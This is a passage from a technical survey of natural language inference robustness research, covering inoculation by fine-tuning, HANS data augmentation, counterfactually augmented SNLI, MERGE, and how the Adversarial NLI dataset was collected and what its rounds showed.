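Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a wrong rule comes from gaps in the training data or from a weakness in the model. They took a model trained on MultiNLI, trained it a little more on examples from a stress test, and measured its accuracy on both datasets again. If a few examples are enough to raise its accuracy on the stress test to the level it reaches on MultiNLI, the original data probably lacked something that the model could easily learn. If its accuracy on the stress test stays lower, the weakness is probably in the model.

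ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation tests, and it stayed accurate on MultiNLI. Extra training barely helped with spelling errors or length mismatch. It closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Three simple rules could score over 80% on the numerical reasoning test, so it contained shortcuts of its own.

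A model can also close the gap on one of these test sets without learning the general rule. Naik and colleagues added a copy of every MultiNLI training pair with "and false is not true" attached, then retrained two models. One of them, a BiLSTM, improved from 51% to 69% accuracy on the negation test. When they changed the phrase in the test to "green is not red", its accuracy was 49%, so it had learned to ignore one phrase but not irrelevant additions in general.

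McCoy and colleagues ran similar checks on HANS, first adding 30,000 new pairs from its templates to MultiNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4%, from 84.1%). DAM, which ignores word order, still labeled only 26% of the pairs correctly where lexical overlap misleads. To see whether BERT had memorized the templates, they retrained it with some of them left out. It scored 84%, up from 8%, on pairs from an unseen template such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors". But on passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", it fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives that didn't entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to reject all passives, which is another wrong rule.

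Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, ran a stricter test by using training examples unlike those in HANS. They swapped the subject and object of MultiNLI sentences to make pairs such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", where the first doesn't entail the second. Adding 1,215 of these pairs to BERT's training data raised its average accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, and adding only 405 gave much of the benefit. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

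Accuracy also improved on constructions that weren't in the added data. On pairs with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", it rose from 33% to 83%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had much of the necessary grammar from its earlier training, but that few MultiNLI examples required it to use that grammar. Passives were an exception, with accuracy reaching only 13%, and BERT may lack the knowledge they require.

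HANS scores also depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on HANS's subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. The 0% in the original HANS paper was therefore one result from a wide range, and it takes many runs to show that a training method improves HANS scores. Starting from differently pretrained copies of BERT adds more variation. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of models gave the same answer to 88% of HANS's non-entailment examples when they shared their pretraining, and to 82% when they didn't.

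*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research that found two groups among the 100 versions, so their differences weren't just noise. One group used syntax, and the other treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. The two groups occupied separate regions of the space of possible weights. Both solutions fit MultiNLI's data about equally well, and scores on its own test set don't distinguish them.

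### Editing pairs to change their labels

The same idea can be used to write training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit existing SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. They call the result counterfactually augmented data. Some workers edited only the hypothesis. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Others edited only the premise. "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" leaves open whether he is fishing, and a worker ruled out fishing by writing "standing with only a camera".

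For each of the two other labels, workers wrote one version of the original pair with an edited premise and one with an edited hypothesis, making four versions in all. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Workers spent about four minutes on each edit and earned 65 cents for it. The training set has roughly 1,700 original pairs and 6,700 edited ones.

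Editing the premise makes clues in the hypothesis useless, because the same hypothesis then appears under all three labels. A hypothesis-only BiLSTM trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original test pairs and 15.4% on the pairs with edited premises. The second score is well below chance because the clues now point to a wrong label. BERT, which saw both sentences, also did badly on the edited pairs.

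| BERT's training data | Original pairs | New premises | New hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on edited pairs raised accuracy on new premises by 20 points and lowered it by about four points on the original pairs. But the gain was measured on test pairs that workers had edited in the same way, so it doesn't show that the model would do better on other data.

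Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals, and tested each version on MultiNLI, the stress tests and GLUE's diagnostic set. The version trained on original and edited pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. On the negation stress test, it did worse than both. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. All three versions scored below 3% on HANS-style examples.

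They attribute the lack of benefit to reduced variety. A minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, so the edited set contains about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Editing a pair takes workers about as long as writing one, so the researchers saw no clear reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edits for test sets, where it helps to change only what decides the label.

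Looser edits may do better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for generating freer rewrites by machine for sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive reviews from negative ones. These rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, sometimes more than edits by people did. The paper didn't test the method on inference.

### Changing the words and keeping the shortcuts

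All these tests deliberately remove clues that models rely on. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) tests whether models also fail when the clues stay in place. Its method, Minimal Expression-Replacement Generalization, takes words that the premise and hypothesis share and replaces them in both sentences. For example, "yellow" becomes "teenage" both in a premise about a yellow dog running in a field and in the hypothesis that the yellow dog is running outdoors. The label, sentence structure and word overlap stay the same.

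The replacements come from BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, models trained to fill in missing words. The procedure has four steps for each shared noun, verb or adjective.

1. Each model proposes 200 words for the gap in each sentence.
2. A filter keeps a word only if the model rates it as more probable there than the original word, it is the same part of speech, and it isn't already in the sentence.
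3. Only words that pass for both the premise and the hypothesis remain.
4. Original pairs ("seeds") with fewer than 20 variants are dropped, and the researchers sample 20 variants for each word class from the rest.

This left 2,222 seeds from SNLI's test set and 7,679 from MultiNLI's development sets. In a final check of 100 variants from each dataset, one of the researchers rated 91% of SNLI's and at least 98% of MultiNLI's as good. Hypothesis-only models still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI ones, so the variants had kept the old clues, as intended.

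The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and other models fine-tuned on inference data. They also tested two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), by prompting them with six solved examples. Accuracy on individual variants was close to accuracy on the seeds. The researchers then used a stricter score, which counts a seed as correct only if the model gets at least a given share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about 50% or lower. From 60% upward, their scores were significantly lower, and the two language models' scores fell especially steeply. Variants with a new verb were generally harder than those with a new noun or adjective.

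Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly, but the 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gets every variant of one seed right and half the variants of another. Its ordinary accuracy on the variants is 75%. Its strict score is 100% when the required share is 50% or less, and 50% when the required share is higher, so it also averages 75% across all required shares. With equal numbers of variants per seed, this average always equals the ordinary accuracy. So if a model is as accurate on the variants as on the seeds, its strict score has to start above its original accuracy and end below it, unless it gets each seed's variants all right or all wrong. We would therefore expect a crossing point somewhere near the middle even from a fairly consistent model.

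The fall at higher thresholds shows that some answers depend on words that shouldn't matter. The effect may be modest for the pairs a model already handles, since models got 97% of the variants right when they had classified the seed correctly.

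## How Adversarial NLI was collected against a model

The researchers who built HANS and the stress tests had to guess in advance which wrong rules a model might have learned, so they could miss weaknesses that nobody had thought of. In adversarial data collection, crowd workers search for weaknesses by writing examples while a model answers them, trying to make it answer wrongly. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a large new NLI dataset. The team came from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Facebook AI Research, and included Adina Williams, the lead author of MultiNLI.

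Nie and colleagues wanted a test that the best models of 2019 would fail and a collection method that researchers could repeat whenever models caught up, as they had quickly done on GLUE. They compare the crowd worker to a "white hat" hacker, who breaks into a system so that its owner can repair it.

### From premise to checked label

The paper calls the procedure HAMLET, for Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training. The task was called "Beat the System" on Mechanical Turk, according to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020).

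1. A worker gets a premise, usually a passage of several sentences, and a required label. The instructions describe the three labels as definitely correct, definitely incorrect, and neither.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that should have that label.
3. The target model labels the pair immediately, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model answers correctly, the worker writes another hypothesis for the same premise and label. This continues until the model errs or the tries run out, after five in round 1 and ten in later rounds.
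5. If the model errs, the worker explains why the required label is right and why the model might have failed.
6. Two other people check the label. If both agree with the writer, the example is a verified error. If only one does, a third person breaks the tie.

If two checkers agree on a label different from the writer's, their label replaces it. If there is no agreement, the team discards the example. At the end of a round, the team sets aside new development and test sets, trains a stronger model on the rest of the data and starts again.

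Nie and colleagues print an example from round 1. The premise is a short biography of Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist who worked for several news outlets "prior to his assassination". The worker had to write a hypothesis that the premise entailed, and wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The target model answered neutral, so the worker had fooled it. The worker explained that an assassination requires a second person, and that the model probably didn't recognize the phrase "laid waste". Both checkers chose entailment, and the pair went into the development set.

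English speakers usually use "lay waste to" for a city or a country, not a person. Someone who only wanted to write a true statement would have written "Somebody killed him". The procedure rewards odd wording as long as the checkers can understand it.

In one example from round 2, the premise defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat and contrasts them with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the required label was contradiction. The model predicted entailment. The first two checkers disagreed, one choosing contradiction and the other neutral, so a third checked the example and chose contradiction.

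Without these checks, the easiest way to beat the model would be to write a hypothesis that doesn't fit the required label. The team therefore paid a bonus only for errors that the checkers confirmed. It also raised the pay as the rounds got harder.

The released data includes workers' explanations for every development and test example but only some training examples, according to the download page, Facebook Research's *Adversarial NLI*. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (2020) points out that explanations in other NLI datasets cover only why the label is right. Adversarial NLI workers also had to explain why the model got it wrong, but some didn't. For the hypothesis "Javier was born in Mexico", about a boxer born in California, the worker wrote only that the paragraph gives California as his birthplace. Workers who did explain the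 model's error were guessing from a few probabilities on a screen.

### Three rounds, each with a stronger model

| | Round 1 (A1) | Round 2 (A2) | Round 3 (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | One large BERT | Several large RoBERTa models | Several large RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and five others |
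| Premises | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

FEVER is a 2018 dataset of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and the team used a version that pairs each claim with the evidence for or against it. Each new target model also trained on the examples from earlier rounds, so a trick that worked in round 1 was less likely to work in round 2.

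The target in round 1 was a single model. A worker who found a phrase that confused it could reuse that phrase with many premises, and the data would then reflect that model's quirks. McCoy, Min and Linzen found that such quirks varied a lot across 100 versions of BERT. For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues therefore trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points. The system picked one copy at random to answer each try, so a trick had to work on most of them to be worth repeating. But the copies shared a design and training data, so they probably also shared weaknesses that other kinds of model lack.

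In the first two rounds, the premises were Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Round 3 added five other sources:

- news articles from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages
- fiction, from a collection of very short stories and a reading test based on children's books
- formal speech, from transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates
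- how-to articles from the website WikiHow
- the longer passages from the fifth RTE challenge

Nie and colleagues wanted to see whether a model trained mostly on Wikipedia would perform well on other kinds of text. The speech transcripts come from the Open American National Corpus, which MultiNLI also used.

The three rounds produced 169,265 examples from 10,776 premises. Each premise in round 1 has about nine different hypotheses, and each premise in the later rounds has 17 or 18. The team collected more examples in later rounds partly because it expected them to be more interesting, and partly because verified errors take longer to find against a better model.

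### The safeguards and the weaknesses they answer

Several of Adversarial NLI's design choices respond to known faults in SNLI and MultiNLI. One fault was that SNLI's captions were short, and Nie and colleagues believed that longer passages would naturally lead to harder examples. Williams, Thrush and Kiela found that premises in Adversarial NLI average 55.6 words, nearly three times as many as in MultiNLI and four times as many as in SNLI. Some of Adversarial NLI's difficulty may therefore come from the length of its premises rather than from the target model.

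In response to Geva and colleagues' work on writers' habits, the team set apart a group of workers whose examples appear only in the test sets, so a model can't have learned their habits during training. The test sets also contain examples by other workers, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned to recognize particular writers.

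The labels in the development and test sets are almost balanced, with 1,070 entailments, 1,068 neutral pairs and 1,062 contradictions in each, so a model that always gives the same answer gets only about a third of them right. The test sets are also balanced across the sources of the premises, so in round 3 Wikipedia supplies only 200 of the 1,200 test examples.

The training set is 42% neutral, 32% entailment and 26% contradiction, although workers had to write for an assigned label. One likely cause is that the training set also includes failed attempts, so a label that takes more tries ends up with more examples. A model trained on this data can learn that neutral is the best guess, which won't help it on the test sets.

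The most important safeguard is that the development and test sets contain only verified model errors. If a hypothesis contains a clue that the target model has learned to use, such as the word "nobody" signaling contradiction, the model will usually answer correctly, and the example then can't enter the test set. This filters out even clues that researchers haven't identified, as long as the target model relies on them. The BERT model from round 1 therefore scores 0% on that round's test set by construction, and this score doesn't measure how often it fails on ordinary text.

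### How often the workers won

The second row of the table below gives the number of examples on which the model's answer differed from the writer's required label. The third row gives how many of those the checkers confirmed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on tries | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
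| Verified errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries per verified error, mean | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Tries per verified error, median | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Seconds per verified error, median | 125 | 189 | 157 | 190 |

The checkers confirmed about 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 and about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. In the other cases, they preferred a different label or couldn't agree on one. Counting every disagreement between model and writer as a model error would roughly double the error rate in the later rounds.

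Nie and colleagues read the falling error rate as a sign that the models were improving, provided that the workers stayed equally good and the premises equally hard. Round 3 added premises from new sources, and the verified error rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia premises alone it fell again, from 8.07% to 6.92%, while on the new sources it was about 9%, judging by the released totals. By then the model had already seen Wikipedia passages in two rounds of training data.

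The model's error rate fell most between rounds 1 and 2, when several things changed at once. RoBERTa replaced BERT, the training data grew to include FEVER and the first round's examples, workers faced a randomly chosen copy of the model instead of a single one, and they got up to ten tries per job. The error rates therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the workers' examples.

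The rise in mean tries from 3.4 to 6.4 has the same problem, since doubling the limit would raise the mean even against an equally weak model. The counts are also unlikely to be one worker's tries at one job. In round 1, half the counts were two or fewer and the limit was five, so a mean of 3.4 would require nearly all the others to be five. The counts may combine several workers' attempts on the same premise.

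The kinds of reasoning used to fool the model also changed. For their 2020 follow-up, Williams, Thrush and Kiela had a linguist tag the reasoning behind the label of all 3,200 development examples. Numbers mattered in 40.8% of round 1's examples, 38.5% of round 2's and 20.3% of round 3's. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, which workers could easily use. One worker used the dates of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake to write that "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", which was true in 2019. The small drop in round 2 is to be expected, since the model had been trained on round 1's examples. The larger drop in round 3 is probably due more to the new premises, since only 3.5% of the examples based on fiction depended on a number, compared with 39.7% of those based on Wikipedia.

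### How many examples fooled the model

All the examples in Adversarial NLI's development and test sets fooled a model, but only a small part of the training set did. Multiplying each round's verified error rate by the number of examples released in that round gives about 3,500 verified errors in round 1, 3,800 in round 2 and 8,800 in round 3, or about 16,000 of the 169,000 examples in total.

This is an estimate because the published rates cover everything the workers wrote, while the released totals leave out examples that the team later discarded. Assuming the largest possible number of discarded examples raises the estimate to just under 18,000.

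The development and test sets contain 6,400 of these errors, which leaves roughly 10,000 in the training set, or 6% to 7% of its 162,865 examples. Most of the other training examples are hypotheses that the target model labelled correctly. In the rest, the checkers replaced the writer's label.

Nobody checked the hypotheses that the model got right, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the training labels could be better. The model's agreement with the writer is some evidence that these labels are correct, but it is weaker evidence than a second person's judgment, because a model can give the required label for a bad reason. For example, if a worker who was asked for a contradiction wrote a vague sentence containing "never", a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction could still agree with the label.

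The labels in the development and test sets have better support. Fleiss's kappa among the writer and the first two checkers was 0.72 in round 1, 0.69 in round 2 and 0.68 in round 3, close to the 0.70 reported for SNLI. But SNLI's figure includes pairs on which the voters overruled the writer or reached no majority, while all such pairs had already been removed from Adversarial NLI's sets.

The kappa values also show how often the third checker was needed. In these sets, either all three votes match or exactly two do. If a share *u* of the examples have three matching votes, the average agreement between pairs of voters is *u* + (1 − *u*)/3. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 1/3, so

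κ = (*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 − 1/3) / (2/3) = *u*

Kappa is therefore approximately the share of examples with unanimous labels. In about 28% of the development and test examples in round 1 and 32% of those in round 3, one of the first two checkers disagreed with the writer, and a third checker resolved the disagreement.

### Earlier and later versions of the method

Nie and colleagues name two forerunners from 2017. One, *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017), describes "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", a competition modelled on one in computer security. Teams of "builders" made systems for two tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive and answering questions about who did what in a sentence. Teams of "breakers" then looked at the systems' output on sample data and slightly changed real sentences. A breaker might turn "I love this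 movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a system would read "mad" as negative. A pair counted as a break only if the system got one version right and the other wrong, because that shows the limits of what it can do. The breakers didn't see the systems' answers to their new sentences as they wrote, and the builders didn't retrain the systems for another round after the scoring.

Adversarial NLI's repeated rounds resemble those of Mechanical Turker Descent, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues developed at Facebook and described in *Mastering the Dungeon* (2017). Two of them, Jason Weston and Douwe Kiela, later worked on Adversarial NLI. In each of five rounds, 30 crowd workers taught a virtual dragon to follow written commands in a text adventure game. The system trained a separate model on each worker's examples, scored it on the other workers' examples and paid bonuses for the best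 scores. It then pooled all the data for the next round. Workers also learned immediately whether the previous round's model already got their example right.

In Yang and colleagues' game, workers gained nothing from examples that were too hard for their own model to learn from, so their best strategy was to write examples slightly beyond that model's current ability. In Adversarial NLI, the bonus instead depended on the model being wrong and the checkers agreeing, whether or not a model could learn anything general from the example.

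The three released rounds of Adversarial NLI are as fixed as SNLI, and models can catch up with them in the same way. Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020) promised that adding new rounds would make the task "impossible to saturate", but that can hold only while people keep collecting them. The Adversarial NLI paper more carefully says that researchers can collect another round if the benchmark saturates.

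*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reported that a fourth round had begun on a public website built for this kind of collection. The round targeted two models with different designs, so that the data would be less closely tied to the weaknesses of one. The premises came from a wider range of Wikipedia's featured articles, and workers explained separately why the label was right and why the model might be wrong. Because the rate of verified model errors found by crowd workers had already fallen below one in ten, Kiela and colleagues expected that finding new errors would increasingly require expert linguists.

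## What the Adversarial NLI rounds showed

Nie and colleagues set aside 3,200 test examples across the three rounds so they could train a model on one, two or three rounds and see what each added round changed. They started from a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, the same model that workers had tried to fool in round 1.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Whole test | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
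|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 19.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| + round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| + rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 50.5% | 90.9% | 85.6% |

Accuracy on the whole test rose by about 31 points, while accuracy fell by less than half a point on SNLI and about one point on MultiNLI. Part of that rise comes from BERT's automatic starting score of zero on round 1. RoBERTa scored 47.6% on the same examples without adversarial training, more than BERT scored after training on round 1. The gains of 20 points on round 2 and 17 on round 3 are better evidence, because workers wrote those examples to fool RoBERTa rather than BERT.

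Adding round 2's examples to BERT's training data raised its score by about 13 points on the round 1 and round 2 test sets, which both use Wikipedia premises, but by only four points on the round 3 test set. Most of the improvement on round 3 came from training on that round's own examples, whose premises come from more varied sources.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary ones

Nie and colleagues argue that more data of the usual kind would not have had the same effect. Their RoBERTa results give this some support. Adding FEVER to the training data raised the model's score on round 1 from 47.6% to 54.0%, but its scores on rounds 2 and 3 changed by about a point or less and stayed well below the 33% expected from guessing. After training on all three adversarial rounds as well, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on rounds 1, 2 and 3.

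RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI's matched pairs. The Adversarial NLI paper points out that BERT needed SNLI and MultiNLI together, about 943,000 examples against 163,000, to reach the same level. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new data, because RoBERTa is the stronger model. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 90.8%, so the adversarial examples got it within 4.5 points of that with about a sixth as many examples. Even this is less surprising given Nangia and Bowman's earlier finding that BERT lost only ten points on MultiNLI when they cut its training data from 393,000 pairs to 5,000.

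Transfer is much weaker in the other direction. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3, both worse than guessing, partly because workers wrote those rounds to fool RoBERTa models.

The paper reports record scores on SNLI and MultiNLI for RoBERTa trained with the Adversarial NLI data, but the new examples contributed little. The model scored 91.0% on MultiNLI's matched pairs with them and 90.8% without them, and it scored 92.6% on SNLI either way.

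### SNLI-Hard and the stress tests

The paper also compares two versions of RoBERTa, one trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER and the other on those three plus Adversarial NLI. The test sets are SNLI-Hard, which contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the stress tests that Naik and colleagues built from MultiNLI. Where a stress test has matched and mismatched halves, the figures are for the matched half.

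| Test | Without Adversarial NLI | With Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI-Hard | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| Numerical reasoning | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Word overlap | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Negation | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| Length mismatch | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Spelling errors | 86.4% | 84.9% |

Both versions score far above DIIN's 72.7% on SNLI-Hard, but all of that improvement comes from RoBERTa. The adversarial examples made no difference on SNLI-Hard, the test most directly related to clues in the hypothesis. That isn't very surprising, since the second version still trained on all of SNLI and could learn the same clues as before.

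Scores did improve on four of the stress tests. The largest gain, 13 points to 82.4% on numerical reasoning, fits the many dates and ages in the first two rounds. But three simple rules can score over 80% on that test, so the result doesn't prove that the model can do arithmetic. Nie and colleagues also tuned every model on each test's development set before testing it. Naik and colleagues had not, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The two versions of RoBERTa can still be compared with each other because both were tuned the same way.

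### What the hypotheses still give away

To check whether adversarial collection had kept clues out of the hypotheses, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa without the premises.

| What RoBERTa saw | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | SNLI, MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% |
| Hypothesis only | Adversarial NLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% |
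| Hypothesis only | All four datasets | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Premise and hypothesis | All four datasets | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

The first row shows that the method worked. A model that has learned the clues that predict 72% of SNLI's labels does no better than chance on Adversarial NLI. The second row shows that the new data has clues of its own. A model trained on Adversarial NLI's hypotheses correctly labels 41% to 51% of the test examples without seeing the premises, compared with 33% for guessing. Each test set has at least 1,000 examples, so chance would explain a difference of about three points, and these differences are eight points or more.

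Including the premise hardly helped on rounds 2 and 3, adding only 2.6 points on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3. Even those gains are doubtful, because the paper also reports a second set of scores for RoBERTa with the premise and the same training data, of 72.1% on round 1, 48.4% on round 2 and 42.7% on round 3. The hypothesis-only model matched that last score.

Nie and colleagues reasoned that this happened because either the test was extremely difficult or the training data was poor. They ruled out poor data because RoBERTa did so well on MultiNLI after training on Adversarial NLI alone. They concluded that the test was so hard that the best model of the time could do no better than guess from the hypothesis.

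Difficulty explains why the premise adds so little, but not why guessing from the hypothesis works at all. If the hypotheses contained no clues and the premises were too hard to use, both models would score about 33%. They scored well above that, so the hypotheses must still contain clues. Both explanations can be true. If the premises are hard to use but learnable, a stronger model should score well above the hypothesis-only model. If the rest of the test were unlearnable, no model would. The largest ALBERT later scored 57% on the development sets of both rounds, more than ten points above RoBERTa's hypothesis-only scores on the test sets, so models could learn something from the premises.

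A model that sees only the hypothesis predicts fewer labels correctly on Adversarial NLI than on SNLI or MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, however, its gain over chance is more than four-fifths of RoBERTa's gain with the premise included, compared with about two-thirds on SNLI and about half on MultiNLI. A score in the forties on rounds 2 and 3 is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the premise.

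The paper doesn't identify the remaining clues, but one candidate is a side effect of how examples were selected. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting easy examples can reverse a clue, and selecting examples that a target model gets wrong has much the same effect. If the model treats a word as a sign of contradiction, the examples it gets wrong that contain the word will mostly have other labels, and the next model can learn the reversed rule.

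The counts in the 2022 version of *ANLIzing*, by Williams, Thrush and Kiela, suggest two more clues to the label. In SNLI and MultiNLI, neutral hypotheses are the longest on average. In Adversarial NLI they are the shortest, at 9.4 words, and contradictions are the longest, at 11.4. The spread within each label is wide, so length is only a weak clue. Numbers may also be a clue. Only 17% of the round 1 examples whose label depends on a number are neutral, against a third of all examples, so a hypothesis with a date in it is probably not neutral. This is less certain, because the linguist tagged the reasoning behind each label, not whether the hypothesis contained a number.

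Some hypotheses can also be judged from general knowledge, without the premise. One in round 3, written for a premise about wrestling, is "Raw is not an anagram of war", which is labeled contradiction.

### Removing the nouns

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted every word of one class, such as all the nouns, from the text. They reasoned that a model that still labels the result correctly must be using something other than the meaning. When they deleted the nouns from MultiNLI's matched development pairs, BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%.

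They then tried RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI.

| Version of the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Trained without nouns, tested on intact text | 57.6% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Trained on intact text, tested without nouns | 43.7% | 36.0% | 32.4% |
| Trained on intact text, tested with the words shuffled | 35.5% | 33.8% | 36.0% |

Talman and colleagues conclude that Adversarial NLI is a better test than MultiNLI because deleting words lowers accuracy more, but that the 57.6% on round 1 shows some clues remain. The comparison is rough because they used a small BERT for MultiNLI and a large RoBERTa for Adversarial NLI, and because a model that scores 44% can drop only 11 points before it reaches chance. On round 3, training without nouns lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, about the same as the 3.0-point drop on MultiNLI.

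A correct answer on damaged text isn't always a sign of a clue, either. For example, BERT correctly labeled a MultiNLI pair whose nouns had been removed, leaving the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". Neither sentence makes sense, but "not all" still contradicts "every single", and a person could pick the right label for the same reason.

On shuffled text, RoBERTa fell almost to chance in all three rounds, below the hypothesis-only model's score on intact hypotheses. The remaining clues are therefore probably not just telltale words, although RoBERTa may have failed simply because it had only seen normal sentences.

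### Writers the models had not seen

Nie and colleagues compared scores on the whole test set with scores on the examples written by workers who contributed only to the test set. They describe the difference as small and conclude that the models don't rely too much on writing style, but their figures are less reassuring.

| Model and training data | Whole test | Test-only writers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
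| BERT, no adversarial data | 19.8% | 19.9% | −0.1 |
| BERT, + round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | 0.8 |
| BERT, + rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | 1.4 |
| BERT, + all three rounds | 50.5% | 46.3% | 4.2 |
| RoBERTa, no adversarial data | 31.1% | 31.4% | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 53.7% | 49.7% | 4.0 |

Before training on Adversarial NLI, a model does no worse on examples by writers who appear only in the test set than on the other test examples. After training on all three rounds, it does four points worse on them. Since the gap appears only after training, it is more likely that the model learned something about the writers in the training data that doesn't carry over to new ones than that the new writers' examples are simply harder.

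The true gap is also wider than four points, because the whole test set includes the test-only writers' examples. If they wrote a third of it, for instance, RoBERTa would score 55.7% on everyone else's examples, and the gap would be six points. RoBERTa's 53.7% doesn't match its three round scores of 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, which average 55.0% when weighted by size. The 53.7% is the average for the second run. If the 49.7% belongs to the first run, the gap is larger still.

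Most of what the models learned carried over to new writers. BERT gained 30.7 points on the whole test and 26.4 on examples from writers who appear only in the test set, or about 86% as much. The lower figure is still the better estimate of how well a model would do on a new person's examples, but the paper's headline results use the higher one.

### The kinds of inference that fooled the models

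Two studies classified the reasoning that the successful examples required. For the original paper, a linguist sorted 500 development examples from each round into types of inference. For *ANLIzing*, a linguist coded all 3,200 development examples with a finer scheme of 40 tags, which took several hundred hours. The linguist gave an example a tag only if a person would need that kind of reasoning to reach the label, and most examples have more than one tag. The table gives the share of examples with each type.

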